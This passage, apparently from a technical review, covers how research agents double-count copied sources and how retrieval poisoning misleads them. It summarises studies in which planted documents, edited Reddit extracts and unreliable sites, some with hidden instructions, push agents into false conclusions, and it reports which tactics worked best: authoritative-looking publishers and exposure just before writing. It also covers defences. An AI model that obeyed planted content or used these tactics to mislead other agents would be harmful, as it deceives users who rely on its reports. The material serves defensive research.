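Some published scores also hide such losses. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test of 18 language models on three reviews. In 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers. One model reached 96% accuracy by rejecting every paper, because nearly all of them were irrelevant. A designer who compares search tools by accuracy could easily choose one that misses most of the evidence. Otto-SR's main result avoids this problem because its developers reported the share of eligible studies it kept.

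Cochrane plans a more independent test of AI review tools, funded by Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes how the test will compare AI tools with human reviewers on 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The organisers will drop a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the eligible studies, or if the upper end of its 95% interval is below 95%. Otto-SR was one of nine shortlisted tools, but Laser AI and Nested Knowledge ranked highest. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two institutions, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge and that he has no personal financial interest in it.

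### Missing sources are hard to notice

In all three cases, filtering by quality did little harm as long as the collection still contained the answers. CompactDS worked without four fifths of its web text, and otto-SR could reject nearly all of its search results because those results included the eligible studies. Narrow collections failed on questions their makers had not planned for, such as recent research for textbooks and competition mathematics for Wikipedia.

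An agent can often recognise an irrelevant passage when it reads one, but it never gets to read the documents its search missed. *PARIS* (2026) describes an AI system that reviewed research on AI-assisted systematic reviews. None of the 123 papers it included dealt with removing duplicate records, although tools for this exist. The system's developers recognised that its search queries had missed this work. A reader without their knowledge might have concluded that nobody had studied the problem.

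A search can return mostly relevant results and still miss much of the relevant material. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes a tool for answering clinical questions that found only 40% of the relevant material, although 88% of its results were relevant. A user who checked only those results would have had little reason to suspect that most of the evidence was missing.

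Designers can test coverage by collecting new questions from users after finalizing the list of sources, then checking how often the collection contains the answer. They can also let the agent search the web when the collection lacks the answer. Lyu and colleagues added passages from Google to the candidates from CompactDS, and scores rose from 53.1% to 53.5% on MMLU Pro, from 55.9% to 56.4% on MATH and from 32.4% to 33.0% on GPQA. These gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, but CompactDS already covered exam subjects well. The web should help more when a question concerns recent events or a subject the collection leaves out.

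## Copies of one source counted as separate evidence

A wide search can find every important page and still provide less evidence than it appears to, because many of the pages may share an origin. The formula for the effective number of sources accounts for this, but an agent can apply it only if it detects the shared origin. Language models often give copies too much weight, even when they can identify where the copies came from.

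Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used a program to search for shared sequences of words in a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the archive and must have left out many copies.

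Agency stories accounted for only 52 of the 150 matched pairs the researchers examined. In 40 pairs the outlets had the same owner, and another 31 pairs shared syndicated material, press releases or republished articles. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices. Two different outlet names are therefore weak evidence that two newsrooms did the reporting.

### A social media claim shown twice

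In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models choose between sources that disagree. All 7,440 conflicts concern invented entities, such as people, buildings and products, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. For each conflict, the researchers gave the model two tables with different but about equally plausible values for one attribute, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was right.

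The researchers first recorded the probability that a model gave to answer A when neither table named a source. They then added sources and recorded the probability again. The model's preference for A's source over B's is

P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any leaning towards A that has nothing to do with the source. Because models tend to favour one position, the researchers also ran every conflict with the tables in the opposite order and averaged the results.

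The models ranked the sources similarly. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually picked a value, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

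Repeating a claim reversed this ranking. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media, and showed the social media claim in three ways. The table gives the average change in the models' preference compared with showing the claim once.

| How the social media claim appears | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 |
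| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 |

With two tables, every model favoured the social media claim, even when both tables came from the same account. With one table that named two accounts, the models kept favouring the government. They responded far more to the repeated text than to the additional person, although only the additional person could have provided new evidence.

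The researchers added a warning to the prompt, telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This moved the answers back towards the government, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking.

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, on conflicts in which one table appeared twice. They trained it to give the probabilities the original model gave without the repetition, and to leave its other answers unchanged. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The improvement carried over to kinds of source that were not in the training examples, which used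 only newspapers and private individuals.

These tests differ greatly from the work of a research agent. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and they are older than the models that current agents use. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would have solved the problem. On the web, copies differ in wording and may each contain details the others lack, so deleting them is harder and can lose information.

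### Telling a model that reports are copies

An agent might do better if it were told which reports share an origin. Metales and colleagues tested this by asking four models whether claims about invented people were true, so the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. In the last two columns, the model saw three identical reports with either a note that all were reprints of one agency story or a table that listed the same original source for each.

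| Model | One report | Three copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies and a note | Three copies and a source table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 1% |

A model that used the note correctly would accept three labelled copies about as often as a single report. None of the four did. Llama and phi4 ignored the note, although Llama responded to the source table. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to both, but it had accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so copies could raise that rate only slightly.

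Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted most strongly to the note and went too far. It accepted 64% of the claims when they came from one report but none when they came from three labelled copies, and it rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. When the researchers let it answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is a reasonable response to one unverified report about a stranger. A wrong label could still mislead the model. Labelling three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut its acceptance from 100% to 36%, and it had no way to check the label.

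The effect of repetition also depends on the task. In the test by Schuster and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B followed a claim that one account repeated. In the test by Metales and colleagues, it accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, compared with 71% when they came from three. The experiments used different formats, and Metales and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model, so neither result shows how Llama treats repetition in general.

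Another experiment found little effect from exact repeats. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems along with messages from a tool or a user that proposed an answer. When the same tool message appeared twice, the models largely discounted the repeat. They gave more weight to a different message that agreed with the first, but it still added 39% to 71% less than the first had. If the two messages were independent, both should have counted in full, so models can also give too little weight to real agreement. Repeats may be easier to discount in arithmetic because a model can work out the answer itself, which it can't do for an invented person's date of birth.

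People make similar mistakes. In the illusory truth effect, which psychologists first reported in 1977, people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Correlation neglect is a different error, in which people treat related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. In experiments that Yousif, Aboody and Keil published in 2019, people were about as convinced by several articles that relied on one original source as by articles that relied on several. The models that followed a single repeated account behaved as people do in studies of illusory truth. But similar behaviour can have different causes, so a remedy that works for people may not work for models.

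### Two papers from one clinical trial

A second paper on the same clinical trial is harder to recognise as repeated evidence than a reprinted news story, because it has a new title, new text and often new results. The LIMIT-2 trial of magnesium, for example, produced a main report in 1992 and a paper on long-term outcomes in 1994, so a reader who counted each paper as a separate trial would count the same patients twice.

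*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models make this mistake. One case uses the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. In one task, the model sees the main report of a trial called STRIVE, a later analysis of STRIVE, and the report of a separate trial, ARISE. It has to pick which of the last two is independent of the main STRIVE report. In another task, run in a separate conversation, the model sees the main STRIVE report and only one of the other two papers. It then judges the claim and marks whether the evidence includes independent corroboration.

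The researchers began with three cases of this kind. In each, GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in 10 of 10 calls. But when it had to combine the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in 5 of 5 calls. It made no such mistake in 45 control calls, in which the prompt either repeated a passage exactly or added nothing, so a program that deletes duplicate text would not have helped.

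Some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. To pick the independent paper, a model only has to compare two candidates, and the question makes clear that independence matters. To combine evidence, it has to assess one paper without a comparison and make several other judgements in the same answer. A research agent's work is closer to the combining task, so an agent that can explain which papers share a trial may still count them separately in its report.

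Grouping the evidence by study stopped GPT-5.5 from counting a second paper on the same trial as independent evidence. In two later cases, Krishna and colleagues labelled each report with its trial and told the model to combine evidence trial by trial. GPT-5.5 had counted the second paper as independent in 4 of 5 calls, and with grouping this fell to 0 of 5 in both cases. It still counted the independent trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the mistake in every call. In one of the original cases, giving GPT-5.5 a general rule about dependent studies was enough to correct the error, but the same rule had no effect on Qwen.

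Only five cases isolate this question, and repeated calls with the same input only measure how stable an answer is, so the results can't show how common the error would be across medicine. The smaller models also returned many answers that failed the format checks, which left some comparisons without a result. A wrongly marked box also doesn't measure how much the second paper raised the model's confidence in the claim.

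Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking an answer and using it. They gave twelve models logic puzzles with a list of conditions that must all hold, along with proposed solutions that each broke at least one condition. When the models only had to check a solution and could write out their reasoning, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the bad ones. When they had to solve the puzzle and saw the same bad solution as a suggestion, they adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected as checkers, and Qwen3 32B, which had rejected every bad solution, adopted them all.

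More reasoning may narrow this gap. On scientific problems, most of the models wrote very little before answering. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which adopted 45% of the wrong suggestions when its reasoning was in the shortest third and 21% when it was in the longest third. Problems that invite longer reasoning may differ in other ways, so the extra reasoning may not explain the drop. GPT-5.5 miscounted the trials even with reasoning set to medium.

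Kawada and Kellis also found that models accept a wrong answer much more readily if it is one they tend to produce themselves. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. This could lead a research agent to double count evidence in another way. If its model learned an error from the web during training and the agent then finds a page with the same error, the page seems to confirm what the model learned, although the page and the training data may have the same original source.

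### What three agreeing reports are worth

One remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once, but whether this is right depends on how the reports from a source are related. Suppose three journalists separately interview the same witness. If their reports agree, the journalists probably reported what the witness said accurately, but the witness could still be wrong.

The worlds that Shao and colleagues simulated work in the same way. Let a be the probability that the witness is right about a yes-or-no question, and e the probability that a journalist reverses the witness's answer. If the true answer is yes, the probability that all three journalists report yes is

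a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³

The first term covers a correct witness whom all three report accurately, and the second a mistaken witness whom all three misreport. If the true answer is no, the probability of the same three reports is

(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³

Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the reports multiply the odds of yes. If a = 0.749 and e = 0.199, any one report is right 65% of the time and the correlation between the journalists' errors is 0.3. The factor is then 0.387/0.135, or about 2.87. One report alone multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and three independent reports would multiply them by 6.4. On the logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.87 corresponds to the weight of 1.70 independent reports mentioned earlier.

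The first report counts as 1, the second adds 0.53 and the third adds only 0.18. Even if every journalist in the country interviewed this witness and all agreed, their reports would together count as no more than about 1.77 independent reports, because the only remaining doubt would be about the witness.

The table shows results for other correlations when someone starts undecided and sees three reports of yes. At every correlation, counting the source once gives a probability of 65%, and treating the reports as independent gives 86.5%.

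| Correlation of errors | Worth in independent reports | Correct probability of yes | Error from counting once (points) | Error from counting all three (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86.5% | −21.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.2% | −9.2 | +12.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% | −3.8 | +17.7 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 | 65.0% | 0 | +21.5 |

Counting several sources as one piece of evidence is exactly right only when they are pure copies. It is nearly right for two papers that analyse the same outcome in the same patients, because they share almost all of their random error. It is too strict for journalists who interviewed the same witness separately, and much too strict for unrelated studies that appear on one website.

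How a rule picks its one report from each source also matters. If two of the journalists report yes and one reports no, their reports together are worth exactly one report of yes, at any correlation below 1. A rule that keeps only the earliest report will sometimes keep the no. Taking the majority of each source's reports avoids this. Averaged over all the patterns of reports at a correlation of 0.3, the mean squared distance from the correct probability is 0.024 for the earliest report, 0.009 for counting everything and 0.005 for the majority. An agent that must give each source one vote should therefore read all of that source's reports first.

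### When counting once makes a model worse

Shao and colleagues then gave models 2,976 problems of this kind, each with three reports from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, how strongly their errors were correlated and which reports shared a source. The models answered each problem as it stood, and again when told to use only the earliest report from each source.

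Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability in nearly every problem without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed the rule perfectly but became less accurate. When the reports erred independently, the instruction raised the models' mean squared error by 0.044. That is about a third of the 0.133 that even a perfect forecaster would have had, since the reports leave real uncertainty. This increase shrank as the correlation rose and disappeared for pure copies.

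Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. The instruction raised its error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by the same amount when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna usually stayed close to the starting probability in the prompt. The instruction slightly improved its answers for independent reports, although the model rarely followed the rule. A designer can't tell whether an instruction helps by checking whether the model follows it, since the two models that followed this one most did not improve and usually lost accuracy.

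A milder instruction was to treat copies as adding no information, treat other reports from one source as possibly adding some, and avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It was safer than the strict rule, doing almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped less where help was needed. For pure copies, it lowered Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict rule.

The strong models did so well partly because the prompt gave them all the numbers. With those numbers, Opus and Sol both matched the correct answer on all 998 problems. In a later run, Shao and colleagues described the correlation only in words and withheld the probabilities for the sources. Opus then matched the correct answer on 319 of the 998 problems and Sol on 435. The experiment therefore shows that strong models can combine dependent evidence when they know the dependence. Web pages don't state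 how strongly their errors correlate, so an agent has to estimate it.

Krishna and colleagues' grouping instruction is less drastic than counting once, because the model still reads every paper and changes only how many trials it counts. Cochrane's handbook similarly advises human reviewers to link all the reports of a study and keep the useful information from each. This suits a research agent better than ignoring everything after the first report, since a later paper may include side effects or longer follow-up missing from the first.

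### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model ignores information about shared origins, the designer can remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and had a program group the copies. The judging model then saw either every report of a claim or only the earliest report from each group. The table shows the share of false claims that phi4 accepted.

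| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Articles reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded articles with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that coordinated without copying | 62% | 61% |

Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share fell from 34% to 24%, because repetition had also led that model to accept true claims. Removing copies corrects the count of sources, but the model still has to judge the remaining evidence.

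The figure for reprints is too favourable because the same program had originally found those groups of articles. In a simulation based on the program's measured success with edited reprints, removing copies cut phi4's acceptance from 57% to 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63% to 47%. Removing copies therefore also helped Gemini, which made the most use of the notes about shared origins.

A good detector can still miss some copies when there are many of them. The program recognises 92% of edited reprints, but with ten reprints there is a 57% chance that it will miss at least one and count it as a second source. A rule that accepts any claim with two separate sources would admit more than half of the false claims reprinted this way. It would also reject every true story that only one outlet had reported.

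Comparing word sequences detected none of the articles that language models had reworded. To detect these, Metales and colleagues measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article did not appear in the earlier one. If the share was below 40%, they treated the later article as a copy. This method caught 91% of the articles reworded by phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs in which two outlets had independently reported the same event.

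The method did much worse on ordinary journalism. When reporters had worked from the same agency story, press release or interview, it recognised the shared source in only 17% of 63 pairs, because reporters usually add names and figures. A program that sorts all reports into copies and independent reports will give such articles the wrong weight whichever group it puts them in. Metales and colleagues suggest also checking agency credits, media ownership, publication times and shared mistakes, as journalists do, but they have not yet tested how many more shared sources this would find.

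## Planted false documents in research agents' sources

In source poisoning, someone places false or slanted content where an AI system will retrieve it. The aim may be to sell a product, steal money or, in state propaganda, shift opinion. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the private key of the developer, who lost about $2,500.

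Wide reading gives an agent more chances to find the truth, but also more chances to meet a planted page.

### From five planted texts to one

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were the first to show this weakness in RAG systems. For each question, they chose a false answer and added five texts supporting it to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts. On Natural Questions, the system gave the false answer 97% of the time, even though the simulated attacker couldn't see the collection or how the search tool and the model worked.

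The size of the collection gave no protection, because a model reads only the few passages that the search returns. Retrieving more passages helps somewhat. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack on a system that used GPT-3.5, an old model, and retrieved 50 passages per question, so the five planted texts made up at most a tenth of them. The system still gave the false answer to 67% of the Natural Questions items, and to 87% and 64% of those in two other sets.

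*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that plants only one text per question, and reports that it was more successful than earlier methods. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 42 papers mainly about attacks that plant content before the search, but only four mainly about defences at that stage, such as checking where a text came from before admitting it.

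### One false document among real search results

A research agent has more opportunities than a simple RAG system to notice that a claim is false. Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents use these opportunities. They took 100 report-writing tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Using their MisKnow-Agent framework, they had a language model invent a false conclusion for each task and write documents supporting it. The documents varied in style and in the authority of their apparent publisher. After checks, 5,933 documents remained.

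The researchers inserted these documents, without publishing any of them, into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker. They ran each agent on three language models, for a total of six configurations. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted documents describe an invented feature of a chemistry program that supposedly solves the problem, and they include made-up accuracy figures and survey results from its users.

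One planted document raised the average share of misled reports from 0% to 54.7%. The share was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so extra copies of the claim made little difference, unlike in the forced-choice tests, where repetition changed models' answers. The documents' position in a list of search results also made little difference, with adoption at 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last.

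The apparent source of the planted documents mattered much more. The table shows the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion when the agent could encounter up to three planted documents.

| Apparent publisher and style | Six open configurations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
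| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Gemini's fall from 54% to 8% shows that an agent can use a publisher's standing to resist false claims. But an attacker can choose which publisher to imitate, and some of the invented institutes used the names of real universities. The look of a research paper is even easier to fake. So an agent that ranks papers above posts, as an evidence hierarchy might suggest, needs to check that each paper and its publisher exist.

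Zhu and colleagues could not alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the false documents through its interface for local sources and left web search on. One document misled 27% of Gemini's reports, and three documents doubled that rate. An agent may reasonably trust material from its user more than a page it found itself, so these rates may not apply to the open web.

Timing had the largest effect. The share of reports that adopted the false documents' conclusion was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared during later research, and 85.5% when they appeared only in the last search before writing. WebThinker did much better than DeerFlow after early exposure (27.7% against 53.3%) but slightly worse after late exposure (87.7% against 83.3%). Its advantage therefore probably came from further reading, which could displace the false claim, rather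 than from better judgement when it wrote the report.

### Models that recognise a false document and still use it

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five language models with web access check every document, and kept only those that all five judged false. The agents ran on three of these models, yet they adopted the false conclusion in 50 to 76% of reports, depending on the configuration. The models could recognise the falsehood when asked to check for it, but often did not use that ability while doing research. Because the study included only documents that all five models had judged false, it does not show how often models would recognise false documents in general.

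More capable models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three on a general ability index but had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker (60%). Intern-S1-Pro scored lowest and had the highest adoption rate in DeerFlow (76%).

The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat every finding as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The other was a second agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report, then corrected or removed any that failed this check.

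| Defence | Adoption rate across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but for Intern-S1-Pro, combining them (62%) did worse than using either one alone (57% and 58%). The checking agent searched the same contaminated results as the first agent, so it could find a planted document again and take it as confirmation. A checker with a separate search tool or a restricted list of sources might avoid this, though the study did not test one.

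The experiment was designed so that the agents would encounter the false documents. The adoption rate is the share of tasks in which an agent retrieved at least one planted document, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which it adopted the planted conclusion. For WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro, that is 72.0% × 76.4%, or 55.0%. DeerFlow retrieved a planted document in at least 94% of tasks. If a real planted page reached only 5% of the agents working on a question, and two thirds of those agents adopted its conclusion, about 3% of the reports would be wrong.

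The agents may also have had little evidence against the false conclusions. Some of these conclusions contradict authoritative sources, but others, like the chemistry feature, concern things that do not exist, so few pages refute them. The 54.7% average therefore does not show how easily one document could overturn a well-documented fact. A careful researcher would still have reported that such a claim rested on a single unconfirmed source.

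### The same Reddit threads for many questions

An attacker who publishes a new page cannot be sure that any agent will find it, so it is easier to add a comment to a page that agents already read. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this risk on pages that the public can write or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

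In one study, three open-source research agents received 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a restaurant. User-generated content made up 17 to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and most of it came from Reddit. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that appeared for two or more questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

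Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack by changing search results before they reached the agent, without altering the live web. For each topic, they picked one frequently retrieved page and added about 13 words to its search extract to promote an invented product, service or business. In one case, an agent recommended an invented restaurant in Austin alongside real ones.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
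|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Runs that retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cited it | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, among runs that retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51% of reports cited the planted text. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the invented item, counting only runs that retrieved the altered page.

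Retrieving more pages did not protect the agents. STORM retrieved the most pages and was the most likely to retrieve the altered one. OmniThink retrieved the fewest and was the most resistant, probably because it passes on only the three extracts most relevant to each section of the report. The three systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Surrounding the planted text with more genuine text did not help much either. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The planted words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, but the agents still named the invented item in 30 to 53% of the reports exposed to it. The topic made a larger difference. In the test with 13 planted words, the agents named an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30% of exposed reports, and an invented alternative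 to a roadside assistance club in 45 to 100%.

Several choices in the experiment favoured the attack. The researchers chose topics that people often look up on forums, and they picked the target pages from the agents' own search records, which a real attacker could not see. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. In a more varied test with 460 questions about medical supplements, the agent encountered the planted text in 21.5% of runs and named a non-existent compound in 10% of reports. However, after an early draft of the paper attracted publicity, moderators of supplement forums reported that people were already attempting such attacks.

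Commercial products differ greatly in how often they cite user-generated pages. On the same 176 questions, such pages received 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations and 0.4% (three) of the 748 from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may have read such pages without citing them. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either product, because that would have required posting false content on the live web.

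### What it costs to drop user-generated content

Blocking the platforms stops this attack because the agent never sees the altered page. To measure the downside, Zhang and colleagues ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agent did not search for replacements for the blocked pages, so it read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

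A language model scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. With blocking, the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26, or about 1%. A measure of how much the sources' texts differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585, or about 3%. These small drops only weakly support the abstract's statement that blocking degrades the reports.

The real loss could be larger. The researchers warn that the scores mainly reflect how well the model writes, and that the diversity measure does not fully capture what is distinctive about forum posts. Neither measure shows whether the advice was good. The only working method for cancelling a subscription may be in a Reddit thread, and a report that omits it could still score well for coverage. People who had tried to follow the advice would be better judges.

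A fixed list of platforms also misses smaller sites that anyone can edit. It makes more sense to vary the rule with the question. An agent researching drug doses can leave out forums and lose little, but one researching restaurants or customer service would lose much of the useful evidence.

The planted comments are hard to spot individually. Filters that look for unnatural text failed because the planted comments read more smoothly than genuine ones, so a filter would have removed genuine comments instead. Comparing finished reports also failed, because a report with the planted recommendation was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on one topic were to each other.

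### Reminders, filters and further searches

Agents also come across unreliable pages when nobody is targeting them. Dong and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 highly ranked search results, or 4.3%, came from content farms or similar sites. If such pages appeared independently, an agent that read twenty results would come across at least one 58% of the time. The researchers also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Searching reversed its yes-or-no answer for 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

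In a controlled test, researchers wrote 300 cases in which one unreliable website appears among genuine search results. The site might lead an agent to repeat misinformation, advertise a product, give a biased or harmful answer, or obey instructions hidden in the page. The researchers tested 17 language models in up to three kinds of agent. GPT-4.1-mini did worst, giving an unsafe answer in 90.5% of trials when it received one set of search results and could not search again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 4.6%, when it could decide what to search for. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers kept only cases that had misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the rates can be used to compare agents but not to estimate how often they fail in ordinary use.

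Reminding the agent that some websites may be unreliable had little effect. Having a separate model screen each search result roughly halved the rate of unsafe answers, although it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable sites. The screening model was GPT-4.1-mini, which had readily relied on such sites when used as the agent. Zhu and colleagues' instruction was more effective than the reminder, perhaps because it told the agent what to do about doubtful claims instead of only warning that they existed.

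A larger search budget helped only when the agent used it. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unsafe answers under three search budgets. A "tool-calling agent" decides when to search but lacks the deep research agent's planning and review steps.

| Agent | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling, free to stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Tool-calling, required to use all searches | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
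| Deep research, free to stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, required to use all searches | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Raising the limit did not help the tool-calling agent because the agent usually stopped before reaching it. Requiring nine searches halved its rate of unsafe answers, and it then did better than the deep research agent. Giving agents more results per search also lowered the rate.

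In these tests the unreliable site appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned genuine pages. That matches the MisKnow-Agent study, where agents resisted false documents better when they had more research left to do. Both results support reading further after finding a surprising claim, ideally with searches aimed at that claim. Further reading would protect less against an attacker whose pages also appeared in the later searches.

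### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads all its passages together, one planted passage can change how it treats the rest. Bin Munir and colleagues built a filter that looks for signs of planted text. It cut the success rate of the basic attack on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. But when they adapted the attack to the filter, it succeeded 32% of the time, or 15% with an extra check by a language model. A defence that does not depend on recognising the planted text would be harder to evade.

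Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, a defence against planted passages, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote, with one vote per passage. Suppose an attacker controls at most m passages. If the leading answer among the other passages is more than m votes ahead of the next one, it wins whatever the planted passages contain, because they can add at most m votes to a rival.

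When an agent takes the majority answer from ten passages, its safety depends on how many are planted and how the genuine ones split. If one is planted and the genuine passages split six to three, the majority answer is safe, because the attacker can only make the vote six to four. If three are planted and the genuine passages split five to two, the attacker can force a tie. If five are planted, the attacker can force a tie even when all five genuine passages agree, so no answer is guaranteed to win.

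Free-text answers need another step, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those alone.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on small, older models with ten passages per question, one of them planted. On a set of questions about recent news, Mistral 7B with the keyword version answered 71% correctly without an attack, and with ordinary RAG 69%. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted passage contained. Actual attacks did less damage than this worst case allows, and with a planted false passage the keyword version was still right 72% of the time, compared with 16% for ordinary RAG.

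This defence benefits from more sources in a way that ordinary reading does not, because each further honest passage that contains the answer adds a vote for it. Increasing the number of passages from two to 20 improved both the accuracy and the guarantee, although the gains were smaller beyond ten. If two of ten passages contain the answer and the other honest ones are irrelevant, two planted passages can match their votes. Generating the separate answers also took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

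A bigger problem for research agents is that many questions need facts from several pages. For example, a film director's name and birthplace may appear only in separate passages. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on such questions and required majority support for each keyword. The attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered correctly only 5% of the time. A less strict setting would lose less accuracy but give less protection. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and defending each separately, which would suit agents that already plan their work this way.

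### Keeping the largest group of documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate answer from each document only to choose which documents to trust. A small model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The program then finds the largest group of documents with no contradictions among their answers, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The language model reads that group together, so it can still combine facts from different pages.

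The table compares the methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten documents. In the attacks, one of the ten contains planted instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions and a quality score out of 100 for short biographies.

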